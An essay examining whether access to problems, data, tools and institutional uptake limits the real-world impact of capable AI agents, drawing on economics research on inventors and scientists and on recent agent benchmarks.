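# Whether access to problems, data and institutions limits the impact of highly capable AI agents

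## What does it mean for access to limit a capable AI agent?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code or search. Its capability is what it can do when it has everything the task requires. Its impact is the change it makes in the world, whether in output, knowledge, health or harm. Studies of inventors and scientists find that equally able people achieve very different amounts depending on whom they meet, what data they can use and where they work. It is unclear whether the same holds for highly capable AI agents. If so, forecasters who predict impact from capability alone will expect too much too early, and rules about what an agent may access become a serious way to limit harm.

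### Agents, capability and test scores

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agentic systems already in use, selects systems that have some autonomy, can pursue a broad objective such as "make money" by breaking it into smaller goals, and can use tools to change their surroundings. A chatbot that only answers questions about tax law would not qualify, but a program that fills in the return and files it probably would.

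Capability is harder to define. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), AI researchers have no widely accepted definition of the word, and tools are part of the difficulty. A system connected to a web browser can do more than before, and the interim report in effect counts this as an increase in capability. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, instead separates a system's "absolute capabilities", the full set of things it could do, from its "available affordances", the resources and opportunities its surroundings offer. The affordances determine which capabilities the system can use at a given moment.

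Apollo's distinction between capability and access is worth keeping here. If access were part of capability, an agent without data would be less capable by definition, and lack of access could never limit a capable agent. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose a compatible test in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, where a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions. Their test concerns general abilities, such as a batter's ability to hit a home run, rather than the ability to hit one on the next pitch. A batter without a bat still has the general ability but can't use it.

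This helps explain why a high test score need not mean a large impact. Harding and Sharadin describe a test as a set of queries, each with a condition for success, often a correct answer fixed in advance. Before the model starts, the examiner has chosen a problem, stated it clearly, provided the material and decided how to recognise a solution. Nobody has to act on the answer afterwards. Outside the test, somebody must do all the preparation and act on the answer, and this work is sometimes left undone.

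A score can also mislead because the test differs from the job. For example, a model that will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies should be tested on plenty of those reviews. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues more broadly, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluating a model doesn't tell us whether products built on it are useful. So when an agent scores well but has little impact, there are at least two possible explanations. It may lack access, or it may be worse at the real task than its score suggests. Much of the dispute over AI's impact is about which of these explanations is correct.

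### One drug, four kinds of access

Suppose an agent can design promising drugs. Given a target (the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on), it returns compounds that are likely to work.

Problem access means having a worthwhile problem, stated clearly enough to work on and to tell whether it is solved. "Cure Alzheimer's disease" is worthwhile but too vague. Dario Amodei notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the disease has some connection with a protein called beta-amyloid but that the details seem very complex, so nobody can give an agent a target with much confidence. "Find a compound that blocks this enzyme but not that one" is a problem an agent can start on today, provided somebody has good reason to think that blocking the enzyme would help patients.

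The agent also needs patient data to learn who develops the disease, how it progresses and who responded to earlier treatments. Data access includes being able to use existing records and to obtain new measurements, and an agent can have one without the other. Hospitals may refuse to share their records, or nobody may have measured what matters. Amodei, who once collected large amounts of protein data, complains that such data are noisy and often omit which cells, or which part of the cell, the proteins came from.

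Deployment access covers who may use a model and which systems, accounts and tools the model may reach. To get the compound made and tested on living cells, the drug agent needs permission to run the laboratory's robots and order chemicals, or at least to give a technician instructions. Apollo Research lists staged release, prompt filters and security measures among the ways a developer can withhold this access.

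Suppose the compound works. A regulator has to accept the evidence, a factory has to make the drug and hospitals have to prescribe it. This is institutional uptake: how far firms, laboratories, regulators and public bodies act on what AI produces and reorganise around it. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Amodei recalls that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. (Amodei calls polio the most difficult case and doesn't expect most uses of AI to go that slowly.)

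The drug can fail at any of these points while the agent's skill at designing drugs stays exactly the same.

### Bottlenecks, and who could remove them

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits the result even when every other input is plentiful. Amodei uses the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Similarly, suppose the drug agent proposes two thousand compounds a month and the laboratory can test only twenty. Proposing twenty thousand would add nothing, but picking a better twenty would help. A bottleneck therefore limits the ways skill can improve the result, but rarely makes skill worthless. If the laboratory buys more robots, the bottleneck moves to another stage, perhaps animal studies or regulatory review.

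Companies have such queues too. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) expect that a firm fitting AI into its existing processes will gain more from using it near the end of a process, where fewer later steps can delay the work. They also suggest that once AI does measurable tasks well, the scarce inputs may be those that AI influences least.

Some limits would disappear if the right person made a decision. A hospital board could release its records, or a laboratory manager could give the agent an account. Other limits take time or physical work to overcome, whatever anyone decides. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies in people often take years. The difference matters for forecasting because a decision can remove only the first kind of limit overnight.

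Real delays usually combine physical limits with human decisions. Clinical trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy, some of which Amodei thinks is unnecessary, but he attributes much of the delay to the drugs themselves. A typical cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a large study to detect whether it helps. Drugs with large effects get approved faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei argues that about two would have been enough. By that estimate, human decisions accounted for about seven of the nine months. An agent capable of designing a better drug would also shorten the physical part of the delay, even though that limit looks external to the agent.

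A limit that somebody could decide to lift can still last a long time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though an upgrade is physically possible and the drawbacks of going without one have become obvious.

### Amodei's question

The question in its present form goes back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2024. Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that it would not transform everything within days, because hardware takes time to build and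 experiments take time to run, but he finds it equally implausible that it would add very little.

Economists speak of the marginal return to labour or capital, meaning how much more comes out when a little more of that one input goes in and the rest stays fixed. Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way. For a given task, how much does being smarter help, and how soon? His guess at the factors that limit those returns has five entries:

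- Speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, even enormous computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
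- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments can hold back things that work technically; Amodei names nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

Only two of the five concern access in the sense used here. The need for data corresponds to data access, and constraints from humans include institutional uptake and part of deployment access. The other three are not matters of access, because granting an agent access cannot make cells faster or the planet less chaotic. Problem access is not on the list. Amodei largely assumes deployment access, since his imagined AI already has the internet, can order materials and can direct experiments. An actual agent has those things only if somebody grants them.

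Amodei expects the limits to restrict AI severely at first, but less over time as AI finds ways around them, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Part of his evidence is that major discoveries often come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a component of bacterial immune systems, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. That delay does look like a shortage of cleverness, but Amodei adds that promising work often waits for years because other scientists won't support it, and it isn't obvious that a cleverer inventor would have fixed that.

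### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that impact closely follows capability. On this view, agents that change little lack some ability, and change will come quickly once they gain it. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls talk of slow economic diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that firms hire people constantly, even though strangers are hard to judge and bad hires are costly, and that a truly human-like AI would be far easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could run as many more as it liked. Patel also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately and expects an AI with general human-level ability to do the same.

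The comparison with immigrants is a good challenge, but immigrants already have some access. A new employee can sign a contract and answer for mistakes in court, and every firm has a routine for giving new employees a login. Where there is no such routine, skill isn't always enough. Immigrant doctors, for example, often have to requalify before they may practise.

The rival hypothesis is that impact depends on access. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) divide the path from a new AI method to its effects into invention, product development, adoption by users, and diffusion through the economy. They argue that every stage has a speed limit, and they expect transformative effects to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that this would hold even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI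 system and better technical design can't remove them. They accept that capability is necessary but claim that it is often insufficient.

The hypotheses predict different things:

| What happens | If impact follows capability | If impact follows access |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model replaces a weaker one and access stays the same | Results improve soon afterwards | Results barely move wherever another input was scarce |
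| An unchanged model gains new data, tools or permissions | Little changes | Results jump |
| Many organisations use the same model | Results are broadly similar | Results differ widely |
| An agent tests well and achieves little | Closer testing turns up a missing skill | A search turns up a missing problem, dataset, permission or willing user |

Some evidence that looks decisive is consistent with both limited access and limited capability. In December 2025, Patel estimated that AI companies earned about a ten-thousandth of what people would pay for models that matched human knowledge workers, and he attributed the gap to the models' limited ability. Slow adoption of capable models would produce the same gap. Early success in programming is also ambiguous. Access is unusually good there because code is easy to check and needs no laboratory, but Amodei is also most confident of the models'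 ability in programming, for much the same reason.

Even a single failure can be hard to classify as a problem of access or of capability. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a person picks up the local version without anyone building a training process. A model that fails at this lacks both labelled slides, which is a matter of data access, and the ability to manage with as few as a person needs, which is a matter of capability.

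The cleanest comparisons hold either capability or access constant. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though "not infinitely fast", and gives an example from his own company's sales. Individual developers and start-ups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months before a large food distributor does. Both get the same product, but the large firm has to get it through legal review, security and compliance, and its leaders have to explain the spending to the managers below them. The access hypothesis predicts such a delay, although Amodei has an interest in this account and a food distributor may have less code to write.

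## How much does access change what talented people achieve?

Economists have spent years comparing what people of similar ability achieve with different levels of access. Some follow people who had similar test scores in youth but different starting points. Others study events, such as a war or a death, that changed people's access but not their ability. Tests measure ability imperfectly, though, and talented people tend to move towards good surroundings, so researchers can easily mistake the effects of ability for the effects of surroundings.

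### Who becomes an inventor

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked US patent records to tax returns to trace the lives of 1.2 million inventors, counting anyone named as an inventor on a patent or application. Among children born between 1980 and 1984, for whom they also had parents' income, about 8 in 1,000 from the richest 1% of families became inventors, ten times the rate among children from the poorer half of families.

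Differences in maths scores explain only part of why children from rich families are more likely to become inventors. Bell and colleagues used scores from New York City's public schools, starting with third grade, when children are about eight. In this group, 1.93 per 1,000 children from the richest fifth of families became inventors, against 0.52 per 1,000 of the others. When the researchers gave more weight to high scorers in the poorer group, so that both groups had the same spread of scores, the poorer group's rate rose to 0.96. Scores therefore account for 31% of the gap. Even among children in the top 5% of scores, those from richer families were more than twice as likely to become inventors.

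We can't attribute the other 69% to access, because a third-grade test misses much of what makes an inventor, and children may inherit different tastes as well as different abilities. By eighth grade, test scores account for 48% of the gap. Bell and colleagues suspect that poorer children start out level and fall behind, but they concede that tests may simply get better at detecting talent as children grow. The New York sample also includes only 452 inventors among about 430,000 children, and most of the people in the study were only around 30 when the records ended.

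Inventors' children are nine times as likely as other children to become inventors, but genes could explain that. What the inventors invented is better evidence. The US patent office sorts patents into 445 narrow technology classes, such as modulators and oscillators, and genes would not explain why someone invents in one of these classes rather than the other.

Bell and colleagues turn this into a simple model. A child patents in class *c* if

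*a*<sub>c</sub> + *βe*<sub>c</sub> > 0

where *a*<sub>c</sub> is the child's ability in that class, *e*<sub>c</sub> is 1 if the father patented in it and 0 if he didn't, and *β* is the effect of exposure. Ability may run in families as strongly as you like. The method only assumes that a child's ability doesn't jump between two very similar classes just because the father happened to work in one of them. Any jump in the child's patenting then reflects exposure.

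Nearly 1 in 1,000 inventors' children patented in exactly their father's class, compared with fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 in the most similar other class. These figures exclude children who shared a patent with their father. Children also tended to patent in the classes where their father's co-workers or their neighbours patented, and the link was 85% weaker for the next most similar classes. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, where many firms make medical devices, in medical devices. Girls tended to patent in the same classes as the women inventors in their area, but the men's classes had no such link.

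Bell and colleagues call this contact with inventors through family or neighbourhood "exposure to innovation". A good school or a general love of science would hardly explain why a child grows up to invent amplifiers rather than antennas, so exposure must pass on something more specific. It could be know-how, useful contacts or the knowledge that such a job exists, but Bell and colleagues can't tell these apart.

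Exposure also appears to affect whether children become inventors at all, not just what kind of inventor they become. Bell and colleagues looked at families who moved once between areas, and compared children who made the same kind of move at different ages. Children who arrived in an inventive area younger were more likely to become inventors. Growing up in an area at the 75th percentile for inventors per head, such as Austin, instead of one at the 25th, such as New Orleans, raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by an estimated 37%. Because few children become inventors, that increase amounts to about 45 extra inventors per 100,000 children.

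The evidence from movers is weaker than the evidence from technology classes because it holds only if families who move when a child is five don't differ in relevant ways from families who move when the child is fifteen. Comparing siblings would remove much of that worry. When Bell and colleagues did so, the estimate stayed about the same but was no longer statistically significant, because so few people invent.

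### The lost Einsteins

Bell and colleagues found that women, minorities and people from poorer families who become inventors do no better than other inventors. Their patents receive about as many citations, and they earn the same or less. If a lack of exposure kept out only mediocre inventors, the members of these groups who still became inventors should be better than average. The researchers therefore conclude that there are many "lost Einsteins", people who would have made important inventions if they had met inventors as children. They acknowledge that discrimination could produce part of the same pattern by holding these inventors back after they enter the field.

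"Who Becomes an Inventor in America?" estimates that the country would have 4.04 times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from the poorer four fifths of families invented at the rate of white men from the richest fifth. That figure assumes the whole gap closes, including any part with causes other than a lack of exposure to inventors. If only exposure changed, so that girls met female inventors as often as boys meet male ones, the study estimates that the gender gap in invention would shrink by about half.

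Having four times as many inventors would not make society four times better off, and might not make it better off at all. Bell and colleagues warn that the people who might have become inventors may be doing other very valuable work, and that adding many new inventors could reduce what each one contributes. The median inventor in their data has one patent application and one citation.

### Equal scores, unequal careers

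The International Mathematical Olympiad sets the same six problems for teenagers from more than 100 countries, which makes ability easier to compare across borders. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed contestants into adulthood. Those from low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants with the same score from rich countries.

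An earlier draft by Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) covers 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Even within this tiny elite, each extra point on the 42-point score was associated with 2.6% more publications. Contestants who just reached a medal threshold did no better later than those who just missed it, so the score seems to matter because it reflects talent rather than because medals help careers.

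Much of the loss came early in their careers. Contestants from poorer countries were less likely to do a doctorate at home, especially if their country had little mathematical research, and they were no more likely to do one abroad. Medallists from developing countries didn't make up for this with prominent careers in other sciences or in industry.

A contest score reflects coaching as well as talent. A teenager who matches a rich-country rival after less coaching may well be more gifted, in which case the study understates the loss. The study also leaves out talented teenagers whom nobody found and sent to the contest. But a contestant who preferred a good job at home to a doctorate hasn't necessarily met a barrier. Agarwal and Gaulé estimate that if contestants from developing countries published at the rich-country rate, the whole group's publications would rise by about 10%.

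### Six times more than whom?

A related finding, that migrants to the United States are "up to six times" more productive, is often quoted, but accounts differ on the comparison group. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021), a study of about 2,200 Olympiad medallists, compares the migrants in its abstract with migrants to other countries. The abstract of the published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2022), does the same. *Skilled Migrants to the U.S. Are Up To Six Times More Productive* (2021), a summary by the think tank ITIF, instead compares them with people who stayed in their home country.

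The results in the 2021 paper support ITIF's comparison group. They compare medallists with the same score, from the same country of origin and the same Olympiad year:

| Where the medallist worked | Citations, relative to stayers | Approximate chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | 1 | 0.8% |
| United States | 5.2 | 6.0% |
| United Kingdom | 2.8 | 1.5% |
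| Other countries | 3.2 | 1.8% |

The "six times" comes from the last column, where moving to the United States is associated with an extra 5.2 percentage points, on a base of 0.8%, in the rate of invitations to a prestigious congress. ITIF's phrase "more productive in scientific research" is too broad a description of that result. For citations, Agarwal and colleagues say "four times more productive", meaning 4.2 times *more*, or 5.2 times as many. Migrants to the United States have only about 1.6 times as many citations as migrants to other countries. The ratio for invitations is roughly three, but it is very uncertain because the figures for migrants to Britain and the other countries don't differ significantly from the figure for stayers.

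Even the corrected numbers probably overstate the effect of moving. American universities choose whom to admit and may see drive or promise that a teenage score doesn't capture. The researchers also couldn't trace 45% of the medallists and counted them all as stayers. People who leave few traces online are unlikely to be productive mathematicians, so counting them as stayers probably lowers that group's average.

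Still, many of those who stayed had wanted to go. In a survey of 610 contestants, 66% of those from developing countries said they would have liked to study in the United States, and 25% did. Lack of money seems to have stopped more of them than visa problems did. In a hypothetical choice between a better university without funding and a lesser one with it, 81% of respondents from developing countries chose the one with funding. Only 11 to 15% of respondents called the immigration climate a very important reason for not applying.

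### When the data open and the journals stop

The examples so far concern access to people and places, while NASA's Landsat programme provides one about access to data. Landsat has the longest record of Earth observations from space, but scientists once had to pay more for its images and faced limits on sharing them. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, examined what happened when the cost fell and the limits loosened, using about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors on almost 3,000 places. Scientists produced substantially more and better research with the images, and the change especially helped those with fewer resources to enter the field. A count of Landsat papers can't by itself separate new science from work by scientists who switched from other data, but the satellites and most of the scientists' abilities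 were the same before and after the change.

The First World War reduced scientists' access to research from enemy countries. German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before 1914. The war delayed foreign journals and split the conferences, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before, which suggests that they didn't know about the new papers, rather than that they read them and refused to cite them.

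Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing fields that had relied on the enemy's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. After 1914, the output of American biochemists, who had relied on enemy research, fell by about 30% relative to that of American biologists, who hadn't. Scientists cut off from the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much as those cut off from the top 3%.

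The comparison removes any other effect of the world war that affected all American scientists equally, and the result holds when the researchers leave out chemists, many of whom were making weapons. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research hadn't died at a higher rate. This is probably the best evidence here that access to knowledge matters for people who are already trained and employed.

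### Mentors and colleagues

The death of a scientist can show how much access to a talented person matters, because the scientist's collaborators lose that access but remain as able as before. Pierre Azoulay and co-authors studied the premature deaths of 112 eminent scientists and found that the work of the scientists' collaborators suffered. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) calls this the first convincing evidence that exposure to such people affects the production of new ideas.

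Waldinger studied the Nazi government's dismissal of professors in the 1930s. Doctoral students did worse when their departments lost good professors, but the professors' remaining colleagues didn't measurably suffer. Iaria and colleagues cite other studies that also find no benefit from having a star in the department. So teaching and working together seem to matter, while mere proximity seems to do little.

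An influx of talented people can even harm others in their field. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that when many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, they crowded out other mathematicians, since the number of university posts and journal pages hardly grew. The newcomers gained access partly by taking places that others would have had.

### The objection from Finland

In Finland, men with fathers at the top of the income scale are about ten times as likely to invent as men with fathers at the bottom. The gap exists even though education is free through university, incomes are fairly equal, and children often end up in a different income bracket from their parents, all of which should keep the number of lost Einsteins low.

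Aghion and colleagues had IQ scores, which the American researchers lacked. The scores came from tests taken during military service, which most Finnish men do at about 20. They used the part of the test on shapes and patterns, which schooling seems to affect least. Their sample has about 350,000 men, including 4,754 inventors. Of the variation in who becomes an inventor that their model captures, IQ accounts for 66%, parental education for 16% and parental income for less than 2%. But IQ accounts for less than a tenth when the outcome is becoming a doctor or a lawyer.

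This is the most serious challenge to the lost-Einsteins argument, but the 66% is IQ's share of the variation that the model explains. The model explains just 1.7% of all the variation in who invents, a low figure that is normal for such a rare event.

The figure also answers a different question from Bell's. It concerns why some men invent and others don't, and Bell asked why rich families produce more inventors. On that question the Finnish data give IQ a smaller role. Having a father in the top 5% of incomes, instead of the bottom fifth, goes with a 2.5 percentage point higher chance of inventing. Allowing for the parents' occupations cuts this to 1.5 points, their education to 0.9, and the son's IQ to 0.7. (The order matters: IQ would take a larger bite if it went in first.)

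When the researchers add the son's own education, it accounts for 97% of the variation captured and IQ for only 2%. IQ still matters, because clever boys get more education. Since much of ability's effect comes from getting people into universities, it makes little sense to divide achievement into one share for ability and another for access.

Six years later, much the same team used data on 1.45 million Finns, including women, to test whether parents' education causes children to invent (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023, *Parental Education and Invention*). Educated parents differ from others in many ways, so to isolate the effect of education, the researchers used the distance between each parent's municipality of birth and the nearest university in the year that parent turned 19. That distance shrank for many people when Finland opened new universities. They estimate that having a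 parent with a master's degree raises a child's chance of inventing by three to five percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.67%.

This effect is surprisingly large, but it applies to families in which distance decided whether a parent went to university. The estimate would be too high if towns near universities favoured invention in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. But they also found that parents' education mattered less after Finland moved all children into comprehensive schools in the 1970s. The reform apparently helped some people become inventors who otherwise wouldn't have, which would be hard to explain if ability alone determined who invents.

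### Ability times access

Better access would give everyone the same gain if ability and access added together, but it would give the most able people the largest gain if they multiplied. In the second case, a 30% drop in access would mean three fewer papers from a scientist who would otherwise write ten, and 0.3 fewer from one who would otherwise write one.

The evidence leans towards access multiplying the effect of talent rather than adding to it. Among richer children in New York, those with high maths scores were much more likely to become inventors, but high scores made little difference among poorer children. In Finland, having a father in the top 5% of incomes adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance that a man of ordinary IQ becomes an inventor, and 2.1 points for a man in the top 5% for IQ. After 1914, the drop in papers published was 5 to 15 times as large for scientists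 with above-median output as for those below the median.

None of these results is conclusive alone. Scientists who publish almost nothing have almost nothing to lose, so the wartime figures would show larger losses among productive scientists even if the effects of talent and access were only additive. In Finland, Aghion and colleagues tested four combinations of IQ with a parent's income or education, and only the one with the father's income was significant. Strict multiplication would also predict a gain larger than 3.3 times, since men with the very highest IQs are five to six times as likely to invent as those in the middle. It is fair to say that talent and access multiply, but only as an approximation.

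Talent can make up for some missing access, but it takes a lot of it. In Finland, sons of fathers in the poorest fifth of incomes who are as inventive as a man of slightly below average IQ with a father in the top 5% have IQs about 30 percentiles higher than his. Making up for not having a father with a doctorate takes about 50 percentiles. These figures come from people who all had free schooling and at least some contact with the educated world, and they may not apply to AI agents, which may need very different things from their surroundings.

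## Do AI agents need guidance and experience as people do?

Contact with inventors may give a child several things, from know-how to the idea of becoming an inventor. An AI agent needs only some of these, so a comparison with people has to consider each one separately.

An AI agent doesn't need inspiration to become an engineer, because its developer trains it on many fields at once and a user then gives it a task. Career choice, role models and the cost of a doctorate therefore have no clear counterpart for agents, although somebody still has to choose which problems they work on.

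Published knowledge matters to agents, but they get most of it from training, which covers an enormous amount of public writing. An agent with a search tool can also look up what was published later. Agents can pass on what they learn more easily than people can, because a developer can copy one agent's notes to every other agent.

AI agents may still need know-how that experts never wrote down, facts private to one organisation, and correction from more knowledgeable people. Researchers can test how much these matter by giving the same model different amounts of each.

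### Instructions from experts

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent can open while it works. The 87 tasks range from detecting network intrusions to analysing laboratory data, and a program checks each result. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, instructions from experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Reviewers rejected instructions that gave away the answer to a particular task. The most useful instructions contained details such as sensible default settings, quirks of a data source and the required file format.

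For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also told the agent to write its own instructions first and then work from those alone:

| Agent | No instructions | Written by experts | Written by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The self-written instructions did harm partly because they contained errors stated with confidence. Some agents also never opened the files they had written, and writing them used up effort that could have gone into the task. The harm seems to depend on the setup. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the benchmark in which self-written instructions lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 percentage points. They did not come close to replacing an expert in either version.

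The 16.6-point gain from expert instructions probably overstates the gain for work in general, because the organisers rejected proposed tasks on which the instructions made no measurable difference. Agents did worse with instructions on 13 of the 87 tasks that were kept, for instance because the recommended method was needlessly heavy. The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at about 10, and software engineering, at about 12. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to training, which covers mathematics and software better. If they are right, gaps in an agent's training are the closest equivalent to a person growing up far from any inventors.

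Agents also have to find the right instructions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) first required agents to load the expert instructions, then let them choose what to load, and later made them search about 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially even while the right instructions were still available. Li and colleagues saw little of this problem, but their agents had only a small folder to search.

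### Facts that only the company knows

Employers usually leave a lot out of their requests. In *GDPval*, a study for OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks that experienced professionals had drawn from their own work, normally with full instructions. In one experiment they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to look in the attached files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. It still had the files, so it had lost guidance rather than data. Only GPT-5 was tested this way, so we don't know how much a professional from outside the company would have struggled with the same short request.

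Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026), in *TILES*, tested how access to the facts themselves affects models' answers. Their 42 tasks come from moving one company's business software to a newer system. Some depend on facts that exist only inside the company, such as how a field in one of its systems corresponds to a field in another. Others can be answered from public documentation, and the rest from the question alone. Five models answered each task with and without passages from a collection of notes about the company and its software.

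With the passages, accuracy rose by 64.3 points on the tasks about private facts, from about 23%, and by 18.1 points on those about public facts. It barely changed where the question was already complete, so the graders weren't simply rewarding longer answers. The gain on public facts shows that a model may not have learned a fact even when it is public. Passages could also distract the models. On one group of tasks, the strongest model's score fell from 98.8% to 90.8% when it was given them.

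The passages also made the models more alike, cutting the gap between the best and worst from 22 points to 8. In the studies of people, by contrast, access seemed to help the most able people most. Part of the difference is that a model that already scores well has little room to gain, and every model closed between 62% and 74% of its distance from a perfect score. A bigger limitation is that people had already found the relevant facts and written them up neatly. Sriram and colleagues also work for Tessera Labs, which sells the kind of system the test favours, and they drew every task from a single customer.

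In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional company with sales records, support tickets and recorded calls. They gave agents access to all of it but left them to find the relevant facts. One question is what discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract sets it at zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for each month with an urgent support ticket, up to fifteen. An agent that finds this promise can calculate the discount from the tickets.

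When the question or a company document stated every rule, agents based on the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. On eight questions that turned on hidden facts, with three attempts at each, the same models were far apart:

| Model, with the same agent software | Rules stated (of 27) | Hidden facts (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 |
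| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 |

(Fable did somewhat better, with 18 of 24, in software that couldn't run code.) So weaker models nearly catch up when someone gives them the facts, but capability matters a great deal when the agent has to find them. I consider this conclusion tentative because each test covers one company and was built by a vendor.

Twelve agents made 72 attempts at two of the eight questions, and only one attempt was correct. For one question, they had to work out which of several similar renewal offers a customer had signed, using the clue that only one was still valid on the day of signing. The strongest agents looked up less on these two questions than on the others and never declined to answer, which suggests that they found something plausible and stopped. Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as the sort of thing an employee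 picks up in the first few weeks. That sounds right, but they didn't test any people, and the agents had access to all the evidence. I think these failures were at least partly due to a lack of capability.

### The experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Unwritten knowledge was also one explanation for the slowdown.

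Developers complained that the AI behaved like a newcomer to the project. It edited the wrong places and didn't know that an odd-looking line of code was needed for older data. Becker and colleagues list this lack of knowledge among five likely causes of the slowdown, along with the AI's unreliability and the developers' expertise. The trial didn't test the AI with the missing knowledge supplied, so it can't show how much of the slowdown came from lacking it.

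The slowdown appears to be over. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown, but both probably understate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of its own staff's work with Claude Code. For seven people in January 2026, it estimated that the tasks they used Claude Code for would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it, and it treats this as a soft upper bound on the savings.

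The tools got better even though the developers' unwritten knowledge presumably remained unwritten. This suggests that greater capability made up for some of the missing context. But the newer agents may also have read more of each project, which would mean they had better access too.

### Learning on the job

A new employee fills such gaps by making mistakes and getting feedback on them. Most agents can't do this by default, because developers stop changing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before releasing it. Unless the software around the model keeps notes, an agent that solves a hard case today can't draw on that work tomorrow.

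Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, added such notes to a simulated bank's customer service agent. The agent handled 97 requests, four times each, and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, it wrote a short rule that it could look up later. In one version, it learned only whether it had succeeded. In a second, it also saw the correct sequence of actions whenever it had failed. Mistral Large, a model that firms can run on their own machines, succeeded 1.6 times as often with notes as without them in the first version, and 2.6 times as often in the second. With corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

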